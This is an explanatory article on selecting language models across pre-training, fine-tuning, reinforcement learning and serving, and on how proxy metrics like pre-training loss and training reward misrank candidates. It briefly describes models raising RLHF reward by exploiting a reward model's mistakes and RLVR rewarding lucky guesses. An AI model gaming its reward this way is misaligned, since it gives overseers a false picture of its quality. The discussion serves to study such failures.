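# Choosing language models on several metrics, and how a single proxy metric misleads automated selection

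## The stages of a language model's life and what is measured at each

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, then train it again to follow instructions and solve problems, compress it, and run it for users. Each stage produces several versions, made with different data or settings or saved at different points in the same training run, and developers have to keep one. The choice is hard because usually no single version is best on every measure.

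Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published scores for checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training). The table shows scores for four successive checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Higher is better in every row.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
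|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | **78.1** |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | **68.1** |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 88.8 | 89.1 | **89.8** | 88.6 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | **37.0** | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat replies) | 69.1 | **78.6** | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The last checkpoint is the best choice for a mathematics assistant. The second looks better for a chat assistant that recalls facts, but the developers continued training after it. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated their tests, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.16 points on PopQA and 0.39 on BigBench-Hard. The six-point fall in factual recall is therefore much larger than the noise, but the 0.7-point lead on BigBench-Hard is less certain because it is under two standard deviations.

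A candidate is one of the model versions being compared. The target metric is what the selection is ultimately meant to optimize, such as the share of real tasks that the model completes after all training and compression. A proxy metric is a measurement used in its place because it takes fewer resources or is available earlier. Almost every measurement in the stages below is a proxy.

### Pre-training

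Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing budget, about 47 of the 56 days that the original Olmo 3 reasoning model needed. A tokenizer cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of those probabilities over a text of N tokens:

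$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The same average on text that the model did not train on is the pre-training loss. Perplexity is its exponential, $e^{L}$, and has a rough interpretation as the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty. Both depend on how the tokenizer cuts the text. For comparisons across tokenizers researchers therefore convert the loss to bits and divide by the text's length in bytes, B, as in this formula from *Byte Language Models* (2026):

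$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

The sentence "The cat sat down" is 16 bytes long. If a model splits it into four tokens and assigns them probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the tokens take 3, 2, 2 and 1 bits to encode, or 8 in total. The cross-entropy is 2 bits per token (1.39 in natural logarithms), the perplexity is 4, and the bits per byte are 8/16 = 0.5. A second model splits the sentence into eight shorter tokens and also needs 8 bits in total. It therefore gives the sentence the same probability and has the same bits per byte, but its perplexity is 2, which makes it look twice as good, because the 8 bits are averaged over twice as many tokens.

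Bits per byte does not fully correct for differences between tokenizers, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows with models that have learned nothing. Such a model spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, so on a text of N tokens and B bytes it scores (N/B) × log₂V bits per byte. A larger vocabulary lowers N/B, because the text splits into fewer tokens, but it raises log₂V, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the product is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two published tokenizers, both with vocabularies of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any learning. Bits per byte is therefore a fair comparison only when models share a tokenizer, since otherwise part of the difference can come from the tokenizer.

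Pre-training loss doesn't capture the effects of later training, and it can misrank models on tasks even before that training begins. It is also hard to interpret mid-run because it depends heavily on the current learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments). To get a steadier reading for their 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart.

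They also changed the text on which they measured loss. Small trial models score no better than chance on many mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, so the team compared them by bits per byte on the correct answer, which improves before a model starts getting answers right. The team trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures of data, fitted a regression from mixture to bits per byte on each task, and chose the mixture with the best predicted average. In a trial on web text with one-billion-parameter models, the chosen mixture beat the natural mixture by an average of 0.056 bits per byte, though 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. This is a sensible use of a proxy, but the team confirmed the choice with the same kind of score they had used to make it. For the next phase, on higher-quality data, they added a more direct check by giving trial checkpoints a quick round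 of instruction tuning and testing the result.

One measure can also improve while another gets worse during pre-training. The last phase trained the 32-billion-parameter model to handle texts of up to 65,000 tokens, but its composite mathematics score fell from 69.7 to 61.4. A selector that used only the mathematics score would have chosen the model from the previous phase, which had been trained on windows of 8,192 tokens.

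### Supervised fine-tuning

A pre-trained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on example inputs paired with desired outputs. Training again minimises cross-entropy, now on the desired outputs, and developers track the loss on unseen examples and benchmark scores. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for the 32-billion-parameter model and shortlisted checkpoints by benchmark score. Rather than relying on benchmark scores alone, they then put a series of informal "vibe-test" questions to each shortlisted checkpoint before deciding. The final version was a weighted average of two checkpoints.

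A low SFT loss means that the model closely imitates the examples, but it does not show whether imitating them improves this particular model. The Olmo team started from a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks and trained it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model that averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks. The checkpoint's average fell to 64.5. The team conjectures that the new answers were weaker than the examples the model had already seen. When they instead paired each answer with a worse one from a much smaller model and trained the checkpoint to prefer the better one, its average rose from 70.3 to 72.9. The SFT loss also does not show how well the model will respond to the reinforcement learning that often follows.

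### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The two main variants differ in where the score comes from.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually uses a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's judgements to score outputs as human raters would. Developers track the average reward, which doesn't measure how far the reward model's scores differ from human raters' judgements. A rising average can therefore mean better answers or answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The preference tuning in the Olmo table has a similar aim but uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

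Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For mathematics, the Olmo verifier normalises the model's answer, compares it with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0; for code, it runs tests. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits this design with removing a component that the model could learn to exploit, but notes that the check reports only success or failure at the end, not where an attempt went wrong. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Many useful outputs can't be checked this way, and the Olmo team went back to using a language model as judge for open-ended chat.

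Average training reward is the main metric to watch in RLVR, but it can rank runs incorrectly. Ettinger and colleagues compared runs trained on one domain each with a run that mixed mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. The mixed run had lower reward in every domain but matched or beat the single-domain runs on later tests. Ranking by reward would have favoured the single-domain runs, including one trained only on instruction following, whose chat scores fell as its instruction-following scores rose.

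Developers also have to choose a verifier. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that a verifier's agreement with an expensive, trusted judge did not consistently predict which one would train the best model. Their experiments covered medical, legal and financial tasks and used more than 11,000 GPU-hours of training. Two cheap verifiers cut the estimated grading bill by about 99%, and the models they trained scored, on average, 1 to 3 points below those trained with the best verifier. The team made this comparison after the fact, so it shows that cheap verifiers can be good enough, but not that a developer would have known in advance which one to pick.

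### Compression and serving

A finished model may still be too large or too slow to run at an acceptable price. Quantization saves memory and time by storing the weights in fewer bits. For example, 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Developers can also prune a model by deleting weights, or distil it by training a smaller model to reproduce its behaviour. At this stage they optimise memory and speed, and check quality by comparing perplexity or a few benchmark scores before and after. An average over many tokens can barely change while one ability deteriorates, so this check can miss damage that matters to users who depend on that ability.

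Serving means running the model for users, and its metrics measure time and load, not the quality of the answers. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) defines time to first token as the delay between a request and the first piece of the answer, including time in the queue, and time per output token as the average time for each token of the answer. Throughput is the amount of work a system completes per second. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) counts as goodput only the throughput that meets a stated latency target, and sets that target at the 99th percentile because a mean can obscure slow requests. For example, if 98 of 100 requests start within 0.2 seconds and two take 10 seconds, the mean is about 0.4 seconds and the 99th percentile is 10 seconds.

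### Automated search over candidates

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that searches over models, architectures or training settings and keeps the one that does best on a specified score. Hyperparameter search varies settings such as the learning rate or batch size, at random or with a statistical model that uses past trials to suggest the next. Architecture search varies the network's structure. In both, a person normally fixes the list of options beforehand. Multi-fidelity search reduces computation by testing many candidates on less data or with smaller models, then testing only the promising ones in full. It works if the smaller tests rank the candidates in roughly the same order as full tests would.

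A newer kind of search uses an AI agent. In the autoresearch loop, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made popular, an agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if bits per byte fall on validation text (text set aside to guide the search). One version of the instructions, in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), lets the agent change almost anything about the model and its training except the data, the tokenizer and the evaluation code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further with an agent that rewrites its own code. The system keeps the versions that do best on hidden evaluations, and it found seven successive improvements in eight days.

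Agents do not necessarily search better than older software. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's task, with the same 24-hour budget and a starting score of 0.991 bits per byte. The best classical method reached 0.9768 and an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, reached 0.9770, a difference much smaller than the spread between repeated runs. A hybrid of the two approaches reached 0.9739. For model selection, the ranking matters less than the fact that all nine methods optimized the validation score of a model with about 50 million parameters after five minutes of training. Nothing in the loop tested whether the winning settings would help a larger model or still help after fine-tuning.

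### The diagnosis of 2023

The question of what an automated search for a language model should optimise goes back to *AutoML in the Age of Large Language Models* (Tornede, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which starts from the time training takes. If one pre-training run takes a month on a thousand GPUs, a standard search over ten hyperparameters, with ten runs for each, takes more than eight years. A joint search over all stages is even less feasible, so developers tune the stages one after another, although the stages interact. For instance, fine-tuning for a specific task can undo some of the earlier training in safe and helpful behaviour.

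Tuning the stages separately means following a different metric in each. The pre-training metric is the weakest, because it stands in for performance on a range of later tasks that nobody has yet specified. The search can therefore end up relying on, in the paper's words, "potentially misleading, noisy, and biased performance indicators". A misleading indicator puts candidates in the wrong order, as the RLVR training reward did. A noisy one changes the order when the measurement is repeated. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the four Olmo checkpoints score within 2.4 points of each other, and repeated runs vary by about 1.5 points. Repeating the test helps with noise but not with the other two faults. A biased indicator favours one kind of candidate for reasons unrelated to its quality, as bits per byte favours some vocabulary sizes.

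Tornede and colleagues wrote that AutoML should optimise the final performance of the system, or at least a very well-correlated proxy, and gave three reasons why this is hard for language models. First, performance has many components, including accuracy, speed, memory and energy use, and their importance depends on the application. To handle this, they pointed to multi-objective search, which can return a set of trade-offs (the Pareto front) instead of a single winner. Second, the downstream task is unknown while the base model is in training. This problem is particular to general-purpose models, and choosing better weights for the components does not remove it. Third, social bias in the output must also count because so many people deal with these models directly, though bias is arguably another component of performance.

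The paper raised this problem early but did not measure its size. It argued from the structure of training, before RLVR and code-editing agents were widely used, and called it "currently unclear" whether approximations that use less compute rank language models in the same order as full training. Later experiments have measured this. *DataDecide* (2025), for example, used small models to predict which training corpora would produce the best one-billion-parameter models, then trained those larger models and counted how often the predictions were right.

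### Scoring a proxy

That count is the pairwise accuracy, the share of candidate pairs that a proxy puts in the same order as the target metric. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which works with the same 25 corpora, calls it decision accuracy. Twenty-five candidates make 300 pairs, and a coin toss would get about half of them right. The other common score is rank correlation, here in Spearman's version, which runs from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. With n candidates, no ties, and d as the difference between a candidate's two ranks,

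$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Five invented models and two invented proxies show how both scores work. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Target: real tasks completed | Proxy 1: pre-training loss (lower is better) | Proxy 2: score after a short trial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% (3) | 2.10 (1) | 33 (5) |
| B | 66% (1) | 2.14 (2) | 41 (1) |
| C | 61% (2) | 2.19 (3) | 39 (2) |
| D | 52% (4) | 2.25 (4) | 36 (3) |
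| E | 47% (5) | 2.31 (5) | 34 (4) |

Five models make ten pairs. Pre-training loss orders two of them wrongly, A against B and A against C, so its pairwise accuracy is 80%. Its rank differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7. The trial run also orders two pairs wrongly, A against D and A against E, and its squared rank differences also add up to 6, so the two proxies are equally good by either score.

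Selecting by loss, though, leads to model A, which completes 58% of tasks, while selecting by the trial run leads to model B, which completes 66%. Pairwise accuracy counts a mistake between the two worst candidates as heavily as a mistake between the two best, and Spearman's correlation gives the top of the list no extra weight. Someone who will keep only one model therefore benefits from separately checking how far the proxy's first choice falls short of the best candidate. Here the shortfall is eight percentage points for loss and zero for the trial run.

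## Choosing a pre-trained model: how far lower loss means a better model

A base model has finished pre-training but has not been fine-tuned. A developer with several base models can fine-tune all of them and compare the results, or fine-tune only the one with the lowest pre-training loss. Choosing by loss is much less work, because it takes a single pass over held-out text, with no answers to generate or grade. Loss also averages over so many tokens that it changes smoothly, while a benchmark score can stay at chance level for a long time and then jump.

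Loss falls predictably as models grow, too. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), described the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens by the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. Researchers estimate all five constants from a set of trained models. A developer can fit the curve to small runs and estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which larger models with lower loss also tended to do better on tasks, both before and after fine-tuning.

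The formula predicts loss from only model size (N) and the amount of training text (D), so it gives two models with the same N and D the same loss, whatever their data mixture or training settings. Evidence that loss can rank models of different sizes therefore doesn't show whether it can rank models of the same size, which is the comparison a developer with a fixed budget usually has to make.

### Loss across generations of models

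Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a model's intelligence comes mainly from training it to predict text, and that most other methods make use of what this training produced. He proposes comparing developers' models by perplexity and published OpenAI's own figures. Log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as cross-entropy loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI also reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

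The loss record covers 13 base models, all of which OpenAI measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it striking how well the loss tracks perceived real-world performance, since it measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks.

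Loss tracks model quality less closely in some cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4.

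Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a more systematic check. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models, which range from 8 billion to a trillion weights, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He predicted each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. Together, they explained 90% of the variation in scores. At equal loss, the predicted score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the yearly gain of the best open-weight models. It made little difference whether he measured loss on code, web text or other material.

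In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), his December reply to Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists Anthropic's figures. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, and scores 137, while o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. Choosing the model with the lowest loss would therefore select GPT-4.5, which scores 12 points below o3.

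These are finished models, though, and o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning for reasoning than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 might have done better than o3 with the same later training. A test of whether lower loss means a better starting point has to compare models of the same size that get the same later training.

### Fifty models of one size

Zeng and colleagues ran such a test on a model with one billion weights. They continued its pre-training on 100 billion tokens in 50 ways, varying the training objective, data mixture, document filtering and learning rate. They then fine-tuned all 50 variants, which form 1,225 possible pairs, on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering questions with a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory.

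They computed perplexity on the Pile, a public collection of varied text, and compared it with four other proxies. Span-corruption perplexity measures how well a model restores short passages deleted from a text. The three few-shot scores measure how well a model does on each group of tasks when given one or five worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The table gives each proxy's pairwise accuracy in predicting how the models rank after fine-tuning.

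| Proxy | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with a document | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | .332 | .380 | .354 |
| Span-corruption perplexity | .703 | .622 | .609 |
| Few-shot, commonsense | .573 | .569 | .525 |
| Few-shot, with a document | .696 | **.766** | .704 |
| Few-shot, from memory | .437 | .447 | .467 |
| Average of all five | .622 | .598 | .564 |
| Learned comparison | **.753** | .727 | **.753** |

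Ordinary perplexity picked the wrong model about two times in three. The few-shot score on questions with a document was the best single proxy overall, and it predicted results on the other two groups of tasks better than their own few-shot scores did. A proxy that resembles the target task is therefore not necessarily a good one. The score for answering from memory with five examples in the prompt was worse than a coin toss at predicting which model would do better at that task after fine-tuning.

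The learned comparison is a classifier that looks at two models' proxy values and predicts which model will do better after fine-tuning. For models i and j, each proxy p contributes four inputs:

$$p_i - p_j,\quad p_i\,p_j,\quad p_i,\quad p_j$$

Five proxies make 20 inputs. The team trained decision trees on pairs drawn from 30 of the models, tested them on pairs from the other 20, and repeated this with 20 random splits. On the same splits, the few-shot score with a document averaged .687, .724 and .683 on the three groups of tasks, so the trees did clearly better on two groups and barely better on the third. They still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

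Most of those errors made little difference. When the team sorted pairs by how far apart the two models were after fine-tuning, the classifier was near chance on the closest fifth and right about 90% of the time on the widest fifth. It also worked as a filter, because its top seven or eight models always included the best one, though that still leaves more than a third of a 20-model test pool to fine-tune. The classifier also needs training examples, which here came from 30 models that the team had already fine-tuned. A developer without such a collection would do better to start with the few-shot score, which requires no training.

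### What remains when only the data differ

Perplexity had a pairwise accuracy of .332, while a useless proxy would score about .5, so perplexity carried information here but usually favored the worse model. The mix of training objectives explains some of this. Half of the 50 variants spent at least part of their training restoring deleted passages, which Zeng and colleagues expected to help with fine-tuning. Ordinary perplexity tests next-token prediction, so it puts these variants at a disadvantage that need not carry over to later tasks. One variant that trained only on restoring deleted passages had the worst ordinary perplexity of all 50, about 3.27, but tied for the top commonsense score, 75.3.

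The published scores for each variant make it possible to remove this effect. Six variants were trained with ordinary next-token prediction at the same learning rate and differ only in their data. Perplexity in the table is the inverse of the value printed in the paper.

| Training data | Perplexity on the Pile | Commonsense score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Seven sources, including books, code and papers | **2.54** | 70.9 |
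| Web pages with some code, books and Wikipedia | 2.57 | 71.4 |
| Web pages with 24% Wikipedia | 2.58 | 71.0 |
| Web pages with 24% code | 2.67 | 70.2 |
| Web pages with 9% code | 2.68 | **71.7** |
| Web pages only | 2.75 | 71.6 |

Perplexity orders 5 of the 15 pairs correctly, no better than in the full set. This is weak evidence because the scores span only 1.5 points and each mixture had a single training run. The result is similar for a second group of six variants, which share a slightly different left-to-right objective, with 5 pairs right, 8 wrong and 2 too close to call. These results suggest that perplexity was not useful for choosing the data for commonsense reasoning.

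The text used to measure perplexity is a likely cause. The Pile contains many kinds of writing, so a model trained on seven sources was trained on more text like it than a model trained only on web pages. Answering commonsense questions may not require that variety. Perplexity on the Pile then partly measures how closely the training mixture resembles the Pile. A developer comparing data mixtures should at least measure loss on text close to the target tasks, such as solutions written by experts.

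Learning rate had a larger effect in the same experiment. Five variants used the same data and the second group's left-to-right objective, and differed only in learning rate, which ranged from 0.0001 to 0.001. From the lowest rate to the highest, perplexity worsened from 2.54 to 2.62, while the commonsense score rose from 70.0 to 73.5. Of the ten possible pairs of variants, one tied on perplexity. In each of the other nine, the variant with the worse perplexity did better after fine-tuning.

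Preferring models with high perplexity would be a mistake. The usual relation between perplexity and later performance was reversed because of the particular settings that Zeng and colleagues varied, and it could return with another set of candidates. They suspect that their classifier learned to exploit the reversed relation, which would make it unreliable on candidates where that relation is absent.

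### Weight decay

Some training settings affect both how well a model predicts text now and how well it learns later. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) study one such setting, weight decay, in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They define plasticity as a model's ability to adapt to new data in further training, and measure it by fine-tuning the model on a task and testing it on that task.

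Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If θ is a weight before the step, θ′ is its value after the usual update, γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, then the new value is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta' - \gamma\lambda\theta$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the weight. With a weight decay of 1.0, each step removes 0.03%.

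Han and colleagues trained five groups of models, varying only the weight decay within each group. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, of which six require written reasoning, five test language and common sense, and one tests safety. The table compares the weight decay that gave the lowest pre-training loss with the one that gave the best average on the reasoning tasks.

| Model group | Training tokens per weight | Best weight decay by loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
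|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Selecting the model with the lowest loss would have meant too little weight decay in four of the five groups. The clearest case is the last group, the OLMo-2 models. With weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, they finished pre-training with losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064. After fine-tuning, the model with a weight decay of 0.3 was the best and the one with 0.1 was the worst. Their perplexities had differed by only about 1%, which a developer might dismiss as too small to matter. But the model with a weight decay of 1.0 also did better than the one with 0.1, even though its perplexity had been about 10% higher, a gap at which few developers would have kept it.

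Lower loss still tended to accompany better results after fine-tuning. Every group included pairs in which the model with the lower loss also did better later, but three groups also had pairs in which it did worse. A weight decay of 10 damaged pre-training badly, and selecting by loss would rightly have ruled it out. Han and colleagues treat the overall correlation as only suggestive because no group had more than ten models. The pairs in which the lower-loss model did worse don't depend on that correlation, since each is a direct comparison between models. In separate trials on one group, higher weight decay still gave better results after fine-tuning when the team varied the pre-training learning rate and the fine-tuning settings.

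The team looks at three possible reasons why weight decay helps. First, a simple linear classifier could predict a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from the internal activations of models with more weight decay, so fine-tuning may start from better-organised information. Second, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine which earlier tokens a model attends to. A lower-rank matrix contains fewer independent patterns, and the team conjectures that this keeps the model from fitting noise. Third, the gap between loss on training text and loss on new text shrank, which indicates less overfitting. All three changes accompany better fine-tuning, but the experiments do not show that any of them causes it.

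The largest model had 4 billion weights, and no model was trained on more than 140 tokens per weight. Han and colleagues accept that lower loss may matter more than plasticity in very large models or much longer training runs. The weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning had already dropped from 1.0 to 0.3 when the OLMo-2 models were trained for longer.

### Lowering the learning rate at the end of training

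Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, because smaller steps let the loss settle at a lower value. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this reduction also helps after fine-tuning. They trained models of one and eight billion weights, either keeping the rate constant after a short warm-up or using one of three common schedules to lower it to zero or a tenth of its maximum. They searched for the best fine-tuning rate separately for each base model, so a poorly matched rate is unlikely to explain the result.

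The constant rate gave the worst loss at both sizes, 0.071 above the best for the smaller model and 0.127 above it for the larger. After fine-tuning, it gave the best average on three benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness, beating the best alternative by 0.3 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger. A lead of 0.3 points on its own could easily be noise, but the pattern recurred in a second experiment.

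That experiment added mid-training, an extra phase on higher-quality text between pre-training and fine-tuning, and tested eight combinations of schedules at each size. Seven of the eight lowered the learning rate at some point. Among those seven, the model with the lower loss scored higher after fine-tuning in 17 of 21 pairs at eight billion weights, and in 19 of 20 pairs at one billion, where one more pair tied. At both sizes, though, the model whose learning rate never fell had the highest loss of the eight and the best score after fine-tuning. At eight billion weights, choosing the model with the lowest loss would have meant a score 2.5 points below the best.

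Yano and colleagues describe the problem as one of choosing stage by stage. Let b be a base model and f a way of fine-tuning it, and let S be the score after the stage named. The usual procedure first fixes the best base model and then looks for the best way to fine-tune it:

$$\hat b = \arg\max_b S_{\text{pre}}(b), \qquad \hat f = \arg\max_f S_{\text{post}}(\hat b, f)$$

The alternative is to choose both together by the final score:

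$$(\hat b, \hat f) = \arg\max_{b,\,f} S_{\text{post}}(b, f)$$

The joint choice can't have a lower final score, because the pair found stage by stage is one of its options, but it needs more fine-tuning. With eight base models and ten fine-tuning rates, the usual procedure takes 10 fine-tuning runs and the joint search takes 80. Both require the same pre-training, since the developer has to train all eight base models before comparing their losses.

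The team's explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the final weights. If a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot, the model sits in a sharp minimum. If the loss hardly rises, the minimum is flat. For a change of size δ in one direction, near a minimum, the loss becomes approximately

$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$$

where h measures the sharpness. Suppose that model A has a loss of 2.60 and a sharpness of 4, model B has a loss of 2.65 and a sharpness of 1, and fine-tuning moves each of them by 0.3. A's loss on the original text rises to 2.78 and B's to about 2.70. A started ahead, but it loses more of what it had learned. Yano and colleagues measured the sharpness of their models and found that the constant rate led to flatter regions. This fits the explanation, though it doesn't prove that flatness caused the better scores.

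### Training for longer

The same idea appears in work on overtraining, which means training a model well past the point where a larger one would have been a better use of the computing budget. Developers overtrain small models because they cost less to serve. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-weight model, after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

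This result is a problem for selection by loss because the two checkpoints come from a single run with one architecture and one recipe. A developer who assumes that the latest checkpoint is the best would normally have no reason to test earlier ones. Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to longer training making a model more sensitive, so that a given change to its weights does more harm. They found the effect with random changes as well as with fine-tuning, so it does not depend on unsuitable fine-tuning data. More pre-training improves the base model but also makes it easier to damage, and beyond some point the damage outweighs the improvement.

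How early that point comes is hard to predict. OLMo-1B had been trained on 2,300 tokens per weight at the better checkpoint, far more than any model in the weight-decay study. The learning rate may also matter. When Yano and colleagues trained models on 2 trillion tokens, the constant rate again gave better results after fine-tuning than the schedules that lowered it. A developer with a long training run can check whether it has passed that point by fine-tuning a few late checkpoints in the same way and comparing them.

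### When loss can decide and when it can only screen

Loss can be used to choose between models of clearly different scale that share a training recipe and will go through the same later training. It can also be used to rule out failed runs, such as those with extreme weight decay. Both uses require that the models have the same tokenizer and are evaluated on the same held-out text.

Among models of the same size, loss should be used only to screen candidates, and only within groups that share a training objective, weight decay and type of learning-rate schedule. The size of the gap in loss is not a reliable safeguard, because models separated by gaps of 0.098 and 0.127 switched order after fine-tuning. Ranking all candidates together and dropping the bottom half is also unsafe, because in the mid-training experiment it would have removed the eventual winner at both model sizes. Taking the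 lowest-loss model from each of two groups, those whose learning rate fell and those whose rate stayed constant, would have kept the winner but required fine-tuning two base models instead of one.

This rule works only if the developer knows which settings affect later learning, and the list is probably incomplete. When the candidates differ in their data, or in a setting whose effect on fine-tuning nobody has measured, it is safer to fine-tune each one briefly than to rank them by loss. Pre-training takes most of the compute, so a few trial runs add little. If reinforcement learning will follow, the developer also needs to know how often each model already reaches a correct answer. The coverage principle deals with this frequency, which average loss does not measure.

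## Testing a cheap early predictor before relying on it

A few-shot score, a short trial of fine-tuning and a loss on expert solutions all take less compute than a full test of the finished model, but none of them is reliable for every set of candidates. Perplexity, for instance, put most pairs in the wrong order for Zeng and colleagues. A developer can find out how good a proxy is by trying it on models whose final results are already known:

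1. Gather past candidates with known target scores. They should differ from each other in the same way as the candidates in the coming decision. If that decision is between data mixtures at one model size, a collection of models of different sizes is a poor test.
2. Compute the proxy for each candidate, using only information that would have been available at the time.
3. If the proxy has anything to fit, such as the weights in a combination of metrics, fit it on some of the models and tasks and measure its ranking on the others.
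4. Estimate how many points of the target metric the proxy's mistakes would have cost.

The past candidates can be models that other developers trained. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2024) took 90 public models from a leaderboard, measured their loss on text from tens of thousands of websites, and calculated how closely the loss on each site tracked benchmark scores. This showed which text to measure loss on, without training any new models. But public models differ in size, data and architecture all at once, so a proxy that ranks them well may rank candidates poorly when they differ in only one setting.

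A proxy also has to beat predictors that are already available. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well language models forecast the effects of changes at a company, and compares the resulting ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. Ranking the models by price per output token alone ordered 67% of the pairs correctly, so a proxy for that task should beat 67%, not just 50%. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared 29 models on translated test questions and on exams written in the local language. The two rankings often agreed closely, but strong models tend to do well on most tests, so the study also checked whether the translated questions added any predictive power beyond model size and language proficiency.

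### Regret and shortlists

Regret is the target score that a developer loses by following the proxy. If candidate i has proxy score x_i and target score y_i, with higher better for both, then

$$\text{regret} = \max_i y_i - y_{\hat\imath}, \qquad \hat\imath = \arg\max_i x_i$$

In the earlier example of five invented models, the regret was eight percentage points for loss and zero for the trial run.

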